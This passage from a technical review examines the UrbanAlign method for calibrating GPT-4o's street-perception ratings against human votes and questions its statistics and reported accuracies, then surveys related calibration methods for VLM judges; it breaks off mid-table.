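The same VLM then answers three prompts in sequence about each pair of images. Only the instructions and the temperature change between prompts.

| Prompt | Temperature | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.3 | Describe both images feature by feature, without judging them |
| Debater | 0.5 | For each feature, argue why image A might score higher and why image B might, and note what is unclear |
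| Judge | 0.1 | Score both images from 1 to 10 on each feature, and name the overall winner or a tie |

The Judge's overall winner is the raw verdict, and its feature scores are the input to the calibration.

Zhang and colleagues argue that using three prompts makes the scores less noisy. By their formula, the variance of a score falls by a factor of 1 + 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the three roles, so fully independent roles would cut it to a third. Averaging three independent scores would have that effect, but this method doesn't average scores. Only the Judge gives scores, and it works from the text that the Observer and Debater prompts produced, so a mistake in the Observer's description can carry through to the final scores.

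The Judge prompt also names the axis and asks for the feature scores and the winner in the same reply. If the model's output already favours street A as the wealthier one, its scores for A's lighting and pavement may rise to match. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls this kind of problem leakage, which means that a concept score carries information into the prediction that doesn't belong to the concept. Leakage can improve accuracy, but it makes the features a less reliable explanation of the result.

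### Fitting weights to similar pairs

The calibration handles one new pair at a time and compares it with reference pairs on which people have voted. For every pair, Zhang and colleagues compute the difference between the two images' feature scores, divided by 10, and the difference between their CLIP encodings, which are lists of 768 numbers. They join the two into one long list:

[α × CLIP difference, (1 − α) × feature difference].

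UrbanAlign selects as neighbours the K reference pairs whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to the new pair's list. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. UrbanAlign includes each reference pair twice, once as (A, B) and once as (B, A) with all signs reversed, so that the fit cannot be biased towards the image on the left.

The weights w then solve

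minimise Σ k_i·(y_i − w·d_i)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the K neighbours. For neighbour i, d_i is the list of feature differences and y_i is the difference between the two images' TrueSkill ratings. The factor k_i = e^(s_i/τ) gives more influence to neighbours with a higher similarity s_i. If D is a table with one row of feature differences per neighbour and W has the factors k_i on its diagonal, the solution is

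w = (DᵀWD + λI)⁻¹DᵀWy.

This is the local ridge regression described earlier, applied to differences between images. The predicted rating difference for the new pair is δ = w·d, where d is the pair's list of feature differences. The first image wins if δ is positive and the second wins if δ is negative, unless one of two rules makes the result a tie. CLIP helps to choose the neighbours but has no weight of its own in the prediction.

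| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| K | 20 | Number of neighbours |
| α | 0.3 | Influence of CLIP on the choice of neighbours |
| τ | 1.0 | How much more the closest neighbours count |
| λ | 1.0 | How strongly the fit pulls the weights towards zero |
| ε | 0.8 | Smallest predicted rating difference that counts as a win |
| θ | 0.6 | Share of neighbours with tied votes above which the pair is a tie |

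The headline accuracy comes from settings tuned separately for each axis, not from these defaults. With τ at 1, closeness matters little once a pair is among the neighbours, since a similarity of 0.9 gives a factor of 2.46 and 0.6 gives 1.82. How local the fit is therefore depends mostly on K.

The rating differences y_i are rough targets. Zhang and colleagues compute the ratings from pairs with at least three votes. Place Pulse has only 249 to 792 such pairs per axis, so many images probably appear in only one pair. The difference between two such images' ratings can reflect little more than which one won and by how many votes.

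### A worked example

The features and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the axis is "wealthy" and the two features are greenery and façade condition. Street A scores 9 for greenery and 4 for façade condition, and street B scores 5 and 6. The Judge picks A, which is far greener. Dividing the score differences (A minus B) by 10 gives 0.4 for greenery and −0.2 for façade condition.

Suppose K is 4 and the neighbours are as follows, each with a factor k_i of 1.

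| Neighbour | Greenery difference | Façade difference | TrueSkill difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 |

In all four pairs, one street is greener. People rated it higher only when its façades were better too.

The squares in each feature column add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the products of the two columns cancel out. The matrix DᵀWD + λI therefore has 1 + 1 = 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each weight is a simple division:

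greenery: 0.5 × (−6 − 8 + 10 + 12) / 2 = 4 / 2 = 2

façades: 0.5 × (6 + 8 + 10 + 12) / 2 = 18 / 2 = 9.

The predicted difference is 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0. The difference is negative and its absolute value is above the tie threshold of 0.8, so the calibrated verdict is B.

Fitting the weights to all the reference pairs might have given greenery a weight of 6 and façades a weight of 5. The prediction would then be 0.4 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, so A would still win.

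The penalty also affects the result. Without it, the weights would be 4 and 18 and the predicted difference would be −2.0. With λ = 2, the difference would shrink to −0.67, which counts as a tie.

### Are the weights the problem?

Zhang and colleagues describe VLMs as "strong *concept extractors* but poor *decision calibrators*". On this view, GPT-4o detects the broken pavement and the new cars but combines them differently from people. Their results for "wealthy" fit this account, since seven of the eight features each predicted people's choice more often than the Judge's verdict did. It fits less well for "boring" and "depressing", the two axes that appeared reversed, because their feature scores become useful only if the regression changes their sign.

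The evidence that the model detects features well is also indirect. Zhang and colleagues check whether a street's cleanliness score predicts votes on "wealthy", not whether people would give it the same cleanliness score. Mushkani's Montreal study offers some support, because agreement between models and people was higher for objective properties than for impressions.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that accurate predictions do not prove that a model's concepts are meaningful. They replaced meaningful concepts with random combinations of a network's internal values, and accuracy remained competitive. With enough random combinations, the final step can reconstruct the original encoding and use that instead of the concepts. UrbanAlign's 5 to 10 scores are probably too few for such a reconstruction.

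They also found that when a VLM supplies the concept labels, random mistakes can cancel out, but consistent ones, such as always reporting sky and clouds together, do not. This finding applies more directly to UrbanAlign. If a VLM gave every leafy street a high score for cleanliness, the regression would have trouble separating the effects of greenery and cleanliness.

The claim that VLMs are poor at the overall decision is based on older models. Several models that He and colleagues tested reached the modest human baseline on beauty and safety, so the weights may have less to correct in a newer model.

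Zhang and colleagues also cite research on concept bottlenecks as showing that predictions through concepts dramatically outperform direct ones, but that research mostly reports the opposite. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that post-hoc concept bottlenecks are often significantly less accurate than the original network unless they add a component that people cannot interpret.

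Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The original model was right 70% of the time. A bottleneck of 170 labelled concepts reached 52%, and one built from CLIP's encodings of 527 concept descriptions reached 60%. Giving the predictor access to the full encoding again raised accuracy to 68% and 69% respectively. The loss was much smaller where a few concepts covered the task. With eight concepts that dermatologists use, a model for detecting malignant skin lesions had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original.

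The two lines of work compare against different baselines. The CIFAR-100 baseline had already learned from the task's labels, so forcing its predictions through a few concepts mainly threw information away. UrbanAlign fits its regression to Place Pulse votes, which GPT-4o's raw verdicts don't use, so an improvement over those verdicts could come mostly from the votes rather than the named features. A fair test has to give other methods the same votes. Zhang and colleagues partly did this by training baselines on the reference pairs, including a network that uses CLIP encodings.

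### The case for local weights

Zhang and colleagues fit new weights for every pair because they expect the signs of wealth to vary from place to place. Planting and cars may matter most in a suburb, while modern buildings and infrastructure may matter most in a city centre. A single set of weights would average over these differences.

The search for neighbours doesn't fully match this reasoning, because it compares pairs by the difference between their two images' encodings. Two suburban streets may both have lawns and driveways, and subtracting one encoding from the other removes much of what they share. The nearest neighbour of a suburban pair that differs in upkeep could therefore be a downtown pair that differs in the same way. To find pairs from the same kind of district, the search would also need to compare what the two images in each pair have in common, for example by using the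 average of their encodings.

The fitted weights vary widely between pairs, which Zhang and colleagues take as support for local fitting. But weights fitted to 20 noisy pairs would vary even if people everywhere judged wealth in the same way. With eight features and 20 neighbours, sampling error is about 40% of the noise variance, by the rule of thumb given earlier. Comparing the local fit with a single ridge regression on all the reference pairs would directly test whether local fitting helps. The published trials varied K, the number of neighbours, only from 10 to 50.

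### The theoretical bound

Zhang and colleagues also give a bound on the error in the weights. It assumes that, for all neighbours of a new pair q,

y_i = w*(q)·d_i + e_i,

where w*(q) is a single set of true weights and the errors e_i average zero and have variance σ². With H = DᵀWD + λI, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, they state that

expected ‖w − w*‖² ≤ σ²·tr(H⁻¹DᵀW²DH⁻¹) / K + λ²‖w*‖².

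The term with σ² comes from noise in the human ratings, and the term with λ² comes from the penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. At the best value of λ, the paper simplifies the bound to a multiple of σ‖w*‖√(n/K), where n is the number of features and K is the number of neighbours. It concludes that the estimation error is small because there are 20 neighbours and only 5 to 8 features. But with eight features, √(n/K) is about 0.63, which isn't small.

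Dividing by K is an error, because H already accounts for the noise reduction from more neighbours by adding up their contributions. In the worked example, each weight is a quarter of a sum of four rating differences, some with reversed signs, so its variance is 4σ²/16 = σ²/4, and the two weights together have a variance of σ²/2. The formula gives σ²/8, which is four times too small.

The bound is also uninformative at the default settings. With λ at 1, its penalty term equals ‖w*‖², the error from setting every weight to zero, so the bound cannot show that the fitted weights are more accurate than all zeros.

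Correcting the algebra would not remove the assumption, which requires all 20 neighbours to share the same true weights. A local method relies on this, but it may not hold. The assumption also requires the effects of anything the feature scores miss to average out to zero. Suppose people rate streets lower when they have boarded-up shops, which none of the features covers. If these shops are more common on the greener street among the 20 neighbours, the errors will not average out, and the fit will understate the weight of greenery.

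### What a calibrated pair costs

The average GPT-4o call used 778 input tokens and 278 output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text or its equivalent for images. At the prices Zhang and colleagues used, each call cost $0.0047. Each pair needs three calls, which together cost about 1.4 cents and take about nine seconds if run one after another. Scoring each image separately with the same three prompts would take six calls for a pair. The regression needs no graphics processor and finishes in under 30 seconds for all six axes.

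Zhang and colleagues report a saving of 98.6% over crowdsourcing, but they compare the cost of rating about 164,000 pairs with the model to the cost of 1.17 million human votes. A human vote costs about 14 cents. Rating a pair with the model costs 90% less than one human vote on the same pair, and about 97% less than the three votes that the study requires. These savings leave out the cost of the human votes on the reference pairs, which are needed to fit the calibration.

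## What the UrbanAlign results show

The main result of *UrbanAlign* is that calibration raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 56.7% of street pairs to 72.2%, averaged over the six perceptual axes. The 56.7% comes from asking the model directly which street looks safer, livelier and so on. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression to the same feature scores, using one set of weights for all pairs, and it reached 61.2%.

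| Axis | Direct question | Judge's verdict, uncalibrated | Calibrated | Kappa after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 61.9% | 68.4% | 81.6% | 0.64 |
| Beautiful | 62.9% | 63.9% | 69.8% | 0.38 |
| Lively | 49.4% | 58.5% | 69.4% | 0.40 |
| Wealthy | 60.2% | 62.9% | 74.0% | 0.48 |
| Boring | 48.7% | 38.9% | 70.2% | 0.41 |
| Depressing | 57.3% | 42.9% | 68.2% | 0.37 |
| Average | 56.7% | 55.9% | 72.2% | 0.45 |

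These accuracies exclude pairs that people judged equal. The three prompts did not help on their own. The Judge's uncalibrated verdict agreed with people about as often as the answer to the direct question, and the whole gain appeared after the regression. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B in place of GPT-4o, the average rose from 54.2% to 72.5%.

The 72.2% is a fair estimate for new streets only if Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings on different pairs from the ones they used for testing. The two versions of the paper describe this differently.

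### Two descriptions of the test

| | February 2026 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed per pair | 3 | 2 |
| Pairs per axis | 249 to 288 | 449 to 1,412 |
| Split | 70% reference, 30% test | 60% reference, 20% validation, 20% test |
| Pairs for choosing settings | No separate set | Validation set |
| Test pairs per axis, without ties | 43 to 50, after a confidence filter | 83 to 260 |

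In the February version, a random search tried 50,000 combinations of settings, including K (the number of neighbours), α (the influence of CLIP on the choice of neighbours) and the share of test pairs to keep after ranking them by confidence. The paper's headline accuracies come from the best combination for each axis. There was no validation set, so the search appears to have selected these combinations using the test pairs themselves.

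The March version describes a sounder design, in which the search uses only the validation set and the test pairs are "never used for any tuning decision". Its test sets are two to five times larger than February's. But the accuracies on all six axes are the same as in February to the first decimal. New test sets of a different size would almost certainly have changed at least some of them.

### Recovering the counts from the percentages

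With a small number of pairs, accuracy can take only certain values. On 49 pairs, 40 correct answers give 81.6% and 41 give 83.7%, and no value between them is possible. A reader can therefore work out which test-set sizes could have produced a given percentage. The table does this for the numbers of pairs listed in the February version. Its last two columns do the same for the uncalibrated verdicts, which the paper presents as coming from the same pairs.

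| Axis | Calibrated, ties left out | Calibrated, ties included | Uncalibrated accuracy reported | Nearest possible values on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 81.6% = 40 of 49 | 76.9% = 40 of 52 | 68.4% | 67.3% or 69.4% |
| Beautiful | 69.8% = 30 of 43 | 66.7% = 30 of 45 | 63.9% | 62.8% or 65.1% |
| Lively | 69.4% = 34 of 49 | 65.4% = 34 of 52 | 58.5% | 57.1% or 59.2% |
| Wealthy | 74.0% = 37 of 50 | 71.2% = 37 of 52 | 62.9% | 62.0% or 64.0% |
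| Boring | 70.2% = 33 of 47 | 68.8% = 33 of 48 | 38.9% | 38.3% or 40.4% |
| Depressing | 68.2% = 30 of 44 | 62.5% = 30 of 48 | 42.9% | 40.9% or 43.2% |

All twelve calibrated accuracies fit the February counts. The tuned settings keep 60% of each test set, and the totals of 52, 45 and 48 are also 60% of the February set sizes before filtering (87, 75 and 80), rounded to whole numbers. Including ties does not change the number of correct answers, so the method did not identify any of the 15 tied pairs as a tie.

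The pair counts in the March version don't match the reported accuracies. The largest test set, for "safe", has 260 pairs, so 212 correct answers would give 81.5% and 213 would give 81.9%, but no number would give 81.6%. For "wealthy", the March version lists 107 pairs, so 79 correct answers would give 73.8% and 80 would give 74.8%, but no number would give 74.0%.

Two other tables in the March version support the same conclusion. One gives 95% confidence intervals for accuracy, calculated by repeatedly resampling the test pairs at random (a bootstrap), and still lists 43 to 50 pairs per axis. The other gives the average and spread of each of the eight regression weights for "wealthy". All sixteen numbers are identical to those in the February version, even though the reported number of pairs rose from 52 to 117.

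The simplest explanation is that the accuracies in the March version come from the February test. The data splits would settle the question, and Zhang and colleagues promise to release them and the code once the paper is accepted. Zhang's CV listed the paper as under review at ECCV 2026, a computer vision conference.

The bootstrap intervals are wide, running from 69.4% to 91.8% for "safe" and from 54.5% to 81.8% for "depressing". The March text states that every lower bound exceeds the direct question's 56.7%, but those for "beautiful", "lively" and "depressing" are below it, at 55.8%, 55.1% and 54.5%. The intervals also treat the settings as fixed in advance, so they leave out any error from choosing them on the same pairs. The same problem affects the paper's claim that the method matches human agreement on safety.

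### Different pairs for different methods

The comparison has four baselines. Two are neural networks trained on the reference pairs, one using image encodings from CLIP and the other using encodings from ResNet-50, an older image model. The third is a classifier that uses CLIP encodings and the share of each image taken up by elements such as buildings and vegetation. The fourth is the direct question to GPT-4o.

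The baselines' accuracies are mostly consistent with the test sets before filtering. On "safe", the CLIP network's 64.4% with ties included is 56 of 87 pairs, and its 66.7% without ties is 56 of 84. GPT-4o's 59.8% and 61.9% are 52 of 87 and 52 of 84. Across four baselines and six axes, 22 of the 24 accuracies with ties included match a whole number of pairs out of 87, 75 or 80. The two exceptions, ResNet-50 and the image-element classifier on "safe", match a whole number of pairs out of 46.

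The baselines had to answer nearly every pair, while the calibrated method answered only the 60% that passed its filter. A method usually does better on the pairs where it is most confident, but at the default settings, keeping only 60% raised the average just from 58.4% to 59.0%, although it added 8.8 points on "safe". The filter alone does not explain the headline result. It matters more when combined with tuning, because a setting can more easily score well by chance on a smaller test set.

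The uncalibrated verdicts fit neither the filtered nor the unfiltered counts. They may come from a set that also excludes pairs on which the model answered "equal", but the paper does not confirm this. Either way, the reported 16.3-point gain from calibration is the difference between accuracies on different sets of pairs.

The trained baselines are also weak. In the February version, they learned from about 200 reference pairs per axis, and on "safe" the ResNet-50 network was right 27.3% of the time, far below a coin toss. The method beat the best of these networks by 15.1 points, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with a network trained on the hundreds of thousands of votes in Place Pulse.

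### The default settings

The default settings, which keep every test pair, give a better idea of what calibration does without the search.

| Axis | Judge's verdict, uncalibrated | Calibrated, default settings | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 68.4% | 66.7% | −1.7 |
| Beautiful | 63.9% | 53.8% | −10.1 |
| Lively | 58.5% | 61.3% | +2.8 |
| Wealthy | 62.9% | 57.1% | −5.8 |
| Boring | 38.9% | 52.8% | +13.9 |
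| Depressing | 42.9% | 58.6% | +15.7 |
| Average | 55.9% | 58.4% | +2.5 |

The average gain is 2.5 points. The six test sets contain about 470 pairs without ties in total, so each average has a standard error of roughly 2 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

The large improvements are on "boring" and "depressing", where the uncalibrated verdicts tended to be the opposite of the human ones. On the other four axes, calibration lowered the average from 63.4% to 59.7%. For "wealthy", kappa fell from 0.26 to 0.13.

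A much simpler correction would have done at least as well. Swapping the Judge's answers on "boring" and "depressing" and leaving the other four axes unchanged would give an average of about 62%. That estimate relies on knowing from the results which axes to swap, but learning whether to swap each axis takes far fewer votes than fitting five to eight weights for every pair.

The default result itself is in some doubt. The March version has a second table that varies only the tie threshold, so the row with the default threshold should repeat the default result. But its average is 61.3% instead of 58.4%, and its accuracy for "wealthy" is 72.3% instead of 57.1%. The paper does not explain the difference. In the second table, the gain still comes from "boring" and "depressing", and the four axes that did not run backwards average 63.1%, almost the same as the 63.4% before calibration.

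Local weights clearly beat the global ridge regression only when the local fit was tuned. The global regression's accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 58.4% and 61.3% for the local fit without tuning. When Zhang and colleagues added the CLIP encodings to the global regression, its accuracy fell to 57.8%. They argue that CLIP helps instead by finding better neighbours, and cite a rise from 55.9% to 58.4% when its influence on the search increases from 0.1 to 0.3. Even 58.4% is below the global regression's accuracy on the feature scores alone.

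### How choosing the best setting raises the score

Suppose the calibrated method has a true accuracy of 58% whatever the settings. On 49 pairs, the standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 49) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

A single test would then usually give a result between 51% and 65%. If an analyst tries several settings and reports only the highest result, the expected figure rises even though all the settings are equally good.

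| Independent settings tried | Expected accuracy of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 30 | 72% |
| 100 | 76% |

The 50,000 combinations in the search were far from independent, because they all used the same pairs and similar settings give nearly the same answers. The effective number of independent tries is unknown, but about 30 would be enough to turn a true 58% into the headline figure. This doesn't prove that the whole gain comes from selection. Some of the tuned settings may suit their axis better, and the published accuracies aren't enough to separate the two effects.

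The best-scoring settings seem to have won at least partly by chance. When Zhang and colleagues varied one setting at a time, average accuracy never rose above 63%. For "lively", accuracy fell from 61.3% to 55.6% when K was raised from 20 to 50, and to 51.4% when α was raised from 0.3 to 0.7. Both changes also lowered accuracy for "wealthy". The winning combination for both categories nevertheless has K at 50 and α at 0.7. Two changes that lower accuracy separately can raise it together, but a search through noisy results would also turn up combinations like this.

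The automatic search for feature lists is a second example, with even fewer pairs. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 69.3% when the best list is chosen for each axis, compared with 58.6% for the best single trial of the 12. They conclude that different axes need different kinds of list. The 11 complete trials averaged only 52.5%.

The trial accuracies correspond to 13 to 18 pairs per axis. For "safe", the lowest was 35.3% (6 of 17) and the highest was 76.5% (13 of 17). If all the lists were equally good, with a true accuracy of 52.5%, the best of 11 independent results on each axis would still average roughly 70%. Zhang and colleagues calculate a 14-point margin of error for the trials by assuming about 160 pairs per axis. With 16 pairs, the same formula gives 44 points, more than the whole range of results for "safe".

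The paper states that the headline result uses the original lists, but the features in the February analysis of the main experiment have the same names as those in the winning lists on all six axes. If the main experiment used the winning lists, its features, like its settings, were selected for accuracy.

### When calibration made the ratings worse

Zhang and colleagues also tested three simpler ways of obtaining the feature scores. The model rated the two streets separately or together, with either one prompt or all three. In one of the results for "wealthy", calibration removed most of the agreement with people.

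| How GPT-4o scored the features | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Each street separately, one prompt | 48.7% | 55.4% |
| Both streets together, one prompt | 63.3% | 42.2% |
| Each street separately, three prompts | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Both streets together, three prompts | 62.9% | 74.0% |

When both streets were in one prompt, the uncalibrated verdicts were as good as those from three prompts and cost a third as much. Calibration lowered accuracy by 21.1 points and kappa from 0.26 to −0.04, which is no better than guessing. When the fit is noisy, a regression fitted to human votes can therefore remove agreement that the model already had.

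Zhang and colleagues conclude that the three-prompt chain is essential because, when the model sees both streets, it beats the single prompt by 31.8 points after calibration (74.0% against 42.2%). But these two scores appear to come from different sets of pairs. The 74.0% is 37 of 50 filtered pairs, whereas the 42.2% fits 35 of the 83 unfiltered pairs, and the 55.4% and 63.9% fit 46 and 53 of the same 83. On unfiltered pairs with the default settings, the three-prompt method scored 57.1%, so its advantage over the single prompt shrinks to about 15 points. In that comparison, too, calibration lowered the three-prompt method's accuracy, from 62.9% to 57.1%.

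### What the study still supports

The reversal on "boring" and "depressing" looks real. Qwen's uncalibrated verdicts agreed with people on 41.5% and 37.4% of pairs, similar to GPT-4o's. This makes random variation in one model's answers a less likely cause, though both tests used the same human votes, so a quirk in those votes would affect both. When asked directly, GPT-4o showed the problem less, agreeing with people on 48.7% and 57.3% of pairs. This supports the earlier suspicion that the feature scoring is at fault, and a correction that uses human votes can repair it.

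The two models' nearly identical calibrated averages, 72.2% and 72.5%, are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that calibration absorbs each model's own biases. But they repeated the search over settings for Qwen, and searching for the best score on small sets of pairs would tend to give both models similar scores even if the models differed.

Some individual features help predict people's choices. For "wealthy", people chose the street with the higher façade quality score in 71.2% of pairs (37 of 52), and the scores for cleanliness and pavement condition were just as accurate. For "safe", greenery and lighting did equally well. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 6 points, and these were the best of several features, so their accuracy may be overstated. However, all eight features for "wealthy" were above 60%.

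Combining the features added little on the four axes that did not run backwards. For "wealthy", the tuned regression and the best single feature each get 37 of 52 pairs right. The paper reports these results as 74.0% and 71.2% because it leaves out ties only for the regression, and it takes the difference as support for using several features.

| Axis | Best single feature | Tuned regression |
|---|---|---|
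| Safe | 37 of 52 | 40 of 52 |
| Beautiful | 29 of 45 | 30 of 45 |
| Lively | 31 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
| Wealthy | 37 of 52 | 37 of 52 |

The regression gains seven pairs out of 201, after a search through 50,000 settings. Selecting the single features after seeing the results also raises their scores, since each is the best of six to eight on the same pairs.

The weights are a poor guide to what makes a street look wealthy. Zhang and colleagues call them directly actionable for urban planners, but on average the regression for "wealthy" gave negative weights to façade quality, pavement condition, vehicle quality and infrastructure condition. Taken literally, these weights mean that repairing a façade would make a street look poorer, even though façade quality by itself was among the best predictors of the street that people chose as wealthier. Correlated features often produce such signs, because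 the regression can give one feature too much weight and offset it with a negative weight on another. Planners would learn more about whether repairs change people's impressions by showing people the same street with and without the repairs.

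## Calibration experiments with other methods and other images

UrbanAlign's test sets were too small to show how much a correction can improve a model's ratings. Other experiments have corrected or supplemented the ratings of frozen models and tested the results on hundreds or thousands of human judgements. Only one uses street scenes, and the others cover photographs, artworks, AI-generated images, answers to questions about images, and medical diagnoses.

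### Borrowing scores from similar streets

A city has too many street images for a VLM to compare every pair. In *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score a small set of anchor images, then assigned scores to the other images based on their similarity to the anchors. (Jiaxin Zhang led this study, and Yecheng Zhang led UrbanAlign.) The anchors were 1,000 street images each from Chengdu and Osaka. GPT-4o compared each anchor with 40 others, and the anchor's score was the number of times GPT-4o picked it as safer, rescaled to a 0 to 10 scale.

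For any other image, CLIP finds the ten anchors with the most similar encodings, and the image receives their weighted average:

score = Σ d_k·s_k / Σ d_k,

where s_k is the score of anchor k and d_k is its cosine similarity to the new image. Suppose an image has only two neighbours, one with a similarity of 0.9 and a score of 6, the other with a similarity of 0.8 and a score of 3. The weighted average is 4.6 and the plain average is 4.5, so the weighting matters little unless the similarities differ a great deal.

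Fifty volunteers compared the Chengdu anchors in the same way, and the team repeated the exercise for Osaka. The team used these votes only to test the scores. GPT-4o supplied the anchors' scores, so no part of the method is fitted to human ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the human votes that each set of scores explains.

| Scores | Chengdu | Osaka |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V's own scores for the anchors | 0.33 | 0.36 |
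| GPT-4o's own scores for the anchors | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned to predict the scores | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Average of the ten most similar anchors | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The borrowed scores appear to fit the votes better than the GPT-4o scores they come from. This is possible because averaging ten anchors removes some of the noise in each. But the GPT-4o figures cover all the anchors, while the borrowed scores were tested only on the 20% held back, about 200 images per city. With that many images, an R² of 0.47 has a standard error of about 0.05. Ten was also the number of neighbours that did best in the Chengdu test. Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues give the human votes as the reference, but they also describe evaluating on the set that GPT-4o scored, so the last two rows may partly measure agreement with GPT-4o.

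The R² values also don't fit the published formula, which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the votes. In Chengdu, GPT-4o's reported errors imply a variance of 0.95 for the votes and GPT-4V's imply 1.95, although both models were compared with the same votes. The R² values are more likely squared correlations, which ignore differences in offset and spread. If so, GPT-4o's scores correlated with the votes at 0.63 in Chengdu and 0.67 in Osaka.

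Even these correlations may overstate how closely GPT-4o matches human judgement, because the volunteers and the model received the same list of signs of safety and danger, such as clean pavements and abandoned buildings. People without the list might have voted differently.

Giving the anchors their human scores instead would tie the results directly to people's votes but leave the VLM's ratings unused. UrbanAlign later used both people's votes and VLM ratings.

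### Weighting several prompts

In Tan's experiment, changing the order of the questions changed Gemini's street scores. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) try to average out this kind of sensitivity in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*. They ask GPT-4o, in several wordings, which of two AI-generated images people prefer. The model returns a probability for each image, and they give more weight to the wordings that best predict human choices.

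They build on an earlier method for text, the Bayesian prompt ensemble. It chooses a weight w_a for each prompt a, with the weights adding up to 1, so as to

maximise Σ w_a·L_a − Σ w_a·log w_a.

L_a is the sum, over the human-labelled pairs, of the log probability that prompt a gave to the image people chose. The first sum rewards prompts that predicted the human choices, and the second rewards spreading the weight over many prompts. At the maximum, w_a is proportional to e^(L_a), which is the product of those probabilities.

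Suppose three prompts are tested on ten labelled pairs. Prompt A gives the image people chose a probability of 0.8 every time, and prompt B gives it 0.7 every time. Prompt C gives it 0.8 nine times and 0.01 once. Multiplying each prompt's ten probabilities gives 0.107, 0.028 and 0.0013, so the weights are 78%, 21% and 1%. Prompt C was right on nine of the ten pairs, but one confident mistake removed nearly all its weight. The method therefore selects for sensible confidence as well as accuracy.

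Slyman and colleagues let the weights depend on the kind of image, since a prompt about lighting may suit photographs better than abstract art. They sort unlabelled images into K groups by their CLIP encodings and learn separate weights for each group. For a new input x, the probability of answer y is

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) Σ_a w_za·p(y | x, a),

where p(z | x) measures how well the image fits group z and w_za is the weight of prompt a in that group.

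The main test used 14,400 test pairs from HPSv2, a collection of human preferences between images generated from the same text. The table shows the results with ten prompts and, where a method needed them, 20 labelled pairs. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A value of 0.142 means an average gap of about 14 percentage points.

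| Method | Labelled pairs | Accuracy | Kappa | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 0 | 66.7% | 0.32 | 0.260 |
| Plain average of ten prompts | 0 | 80.4% | 0.60 | 0.142 |
| Best single prompt on the labelled pairs | 20 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 0.127 |
| Bayesian ensemble, same weights for all images | 20 | 81.0% | 0.60 | 0.114 |
| Bayesian ensemble, weights by kind of image | 20 | 82.0% | 0.63 | 0.091 |

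Nearly all of the gain in accuracy over a random prompt came from plain averaging, which needs no human labels. The learned weights added 1.6 points. They mainly improved the confidence estimates, cutting the calibration error of the plain average by about a third. With 50 labelled pairs, the best single prompt ranked the answers slightly better than the image-dependent ensemble (area under the precision-recall curve of 0.854 versus 0.845).

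It is less clear that matching prompts to kinds of image caused the improvement. Accuracy stayed at 82% and calibration error at 0.09 whether there were 4 groups or 64, even though with 64 groups and only 20 labelled pairs, most groups would have had few labels of their own. The improvement could also have come from more even weights. As printed, the formula for the grouped version counts the term that spreads the weights once for every labelled pair, which would change the weights in the example to about 40%, 35% and 26%. Comparing the grouped version with an ungrouped ensemble whose weights are just as even would separate the two effects.

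Another test used pairs of MJ-Bench images showing people of different ages, genders and social backgrounds in the same occupation or course of study. Slyman and colleagues assumed that neither image in a pair should be preferred, so the ideal confidence is 50%. With ten prompts and 20 labelled pairs, average confidence was 83.9% for a random prompt, 70.5% for the image-dependent ensemble and 65.6% for the plain average.

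They call their ensemble the fairest method that still performs well, but the test has no human ratings to confirm that the pairs are equal. Average confidence also can't reveal bias, because a judge that always favoured men with 60% confidence would score better than one that favoured men and women equally often with 80% confidence.

### Putting an interval around a rating

When a model outputs a rating rather than a choice, an analyst can express the uncertainty as a range. Conformal prediction calculates this range from the model's past errors. Suppose people have rated nine images, and the model's errors on them, from smallest to largest, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.8 points. For an 80% interval, the analyst takes the error at position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 1.2. If the model rates a new image 6, the interval runs from 4.8 to 7.2.

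If the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. There is therefore an 8 in 10 chance that it is among the smallest eight, and so no larger than 1.2. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors. A 90% interval would use the ninth error, 1.8, and run from 4.2 to 7.8.

The guarantee fails if the new images differ from the calibration images, so an interval fitted to streets in one city carries no guarantee in another. It also holds only on average over all images, not for each kind of image.

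In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to three judges. Their main benchmark has 5,717 answers from other models to questions about images, and one person had scored each answer from 1 to 5. The judges rated these answers, not the images. For each answer, a small network trained on human scores turned a judge's probabilities for the five possible scores into a distribution of likely human scores. The conformal step then set how much of that distribution the 90% interval had to include.

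The last row of the table is a baseline that uses the published counts of human scores and no judge. It scores every answer 4, the most common human score. Its interval is 2 to 5 for most answers, widened to 1 to 5 for about one in nine to reach 90% coverage.

| Judge | Exact matches | Within one point | Mean absolute error | Pearson correlation | Width of 90% interval |
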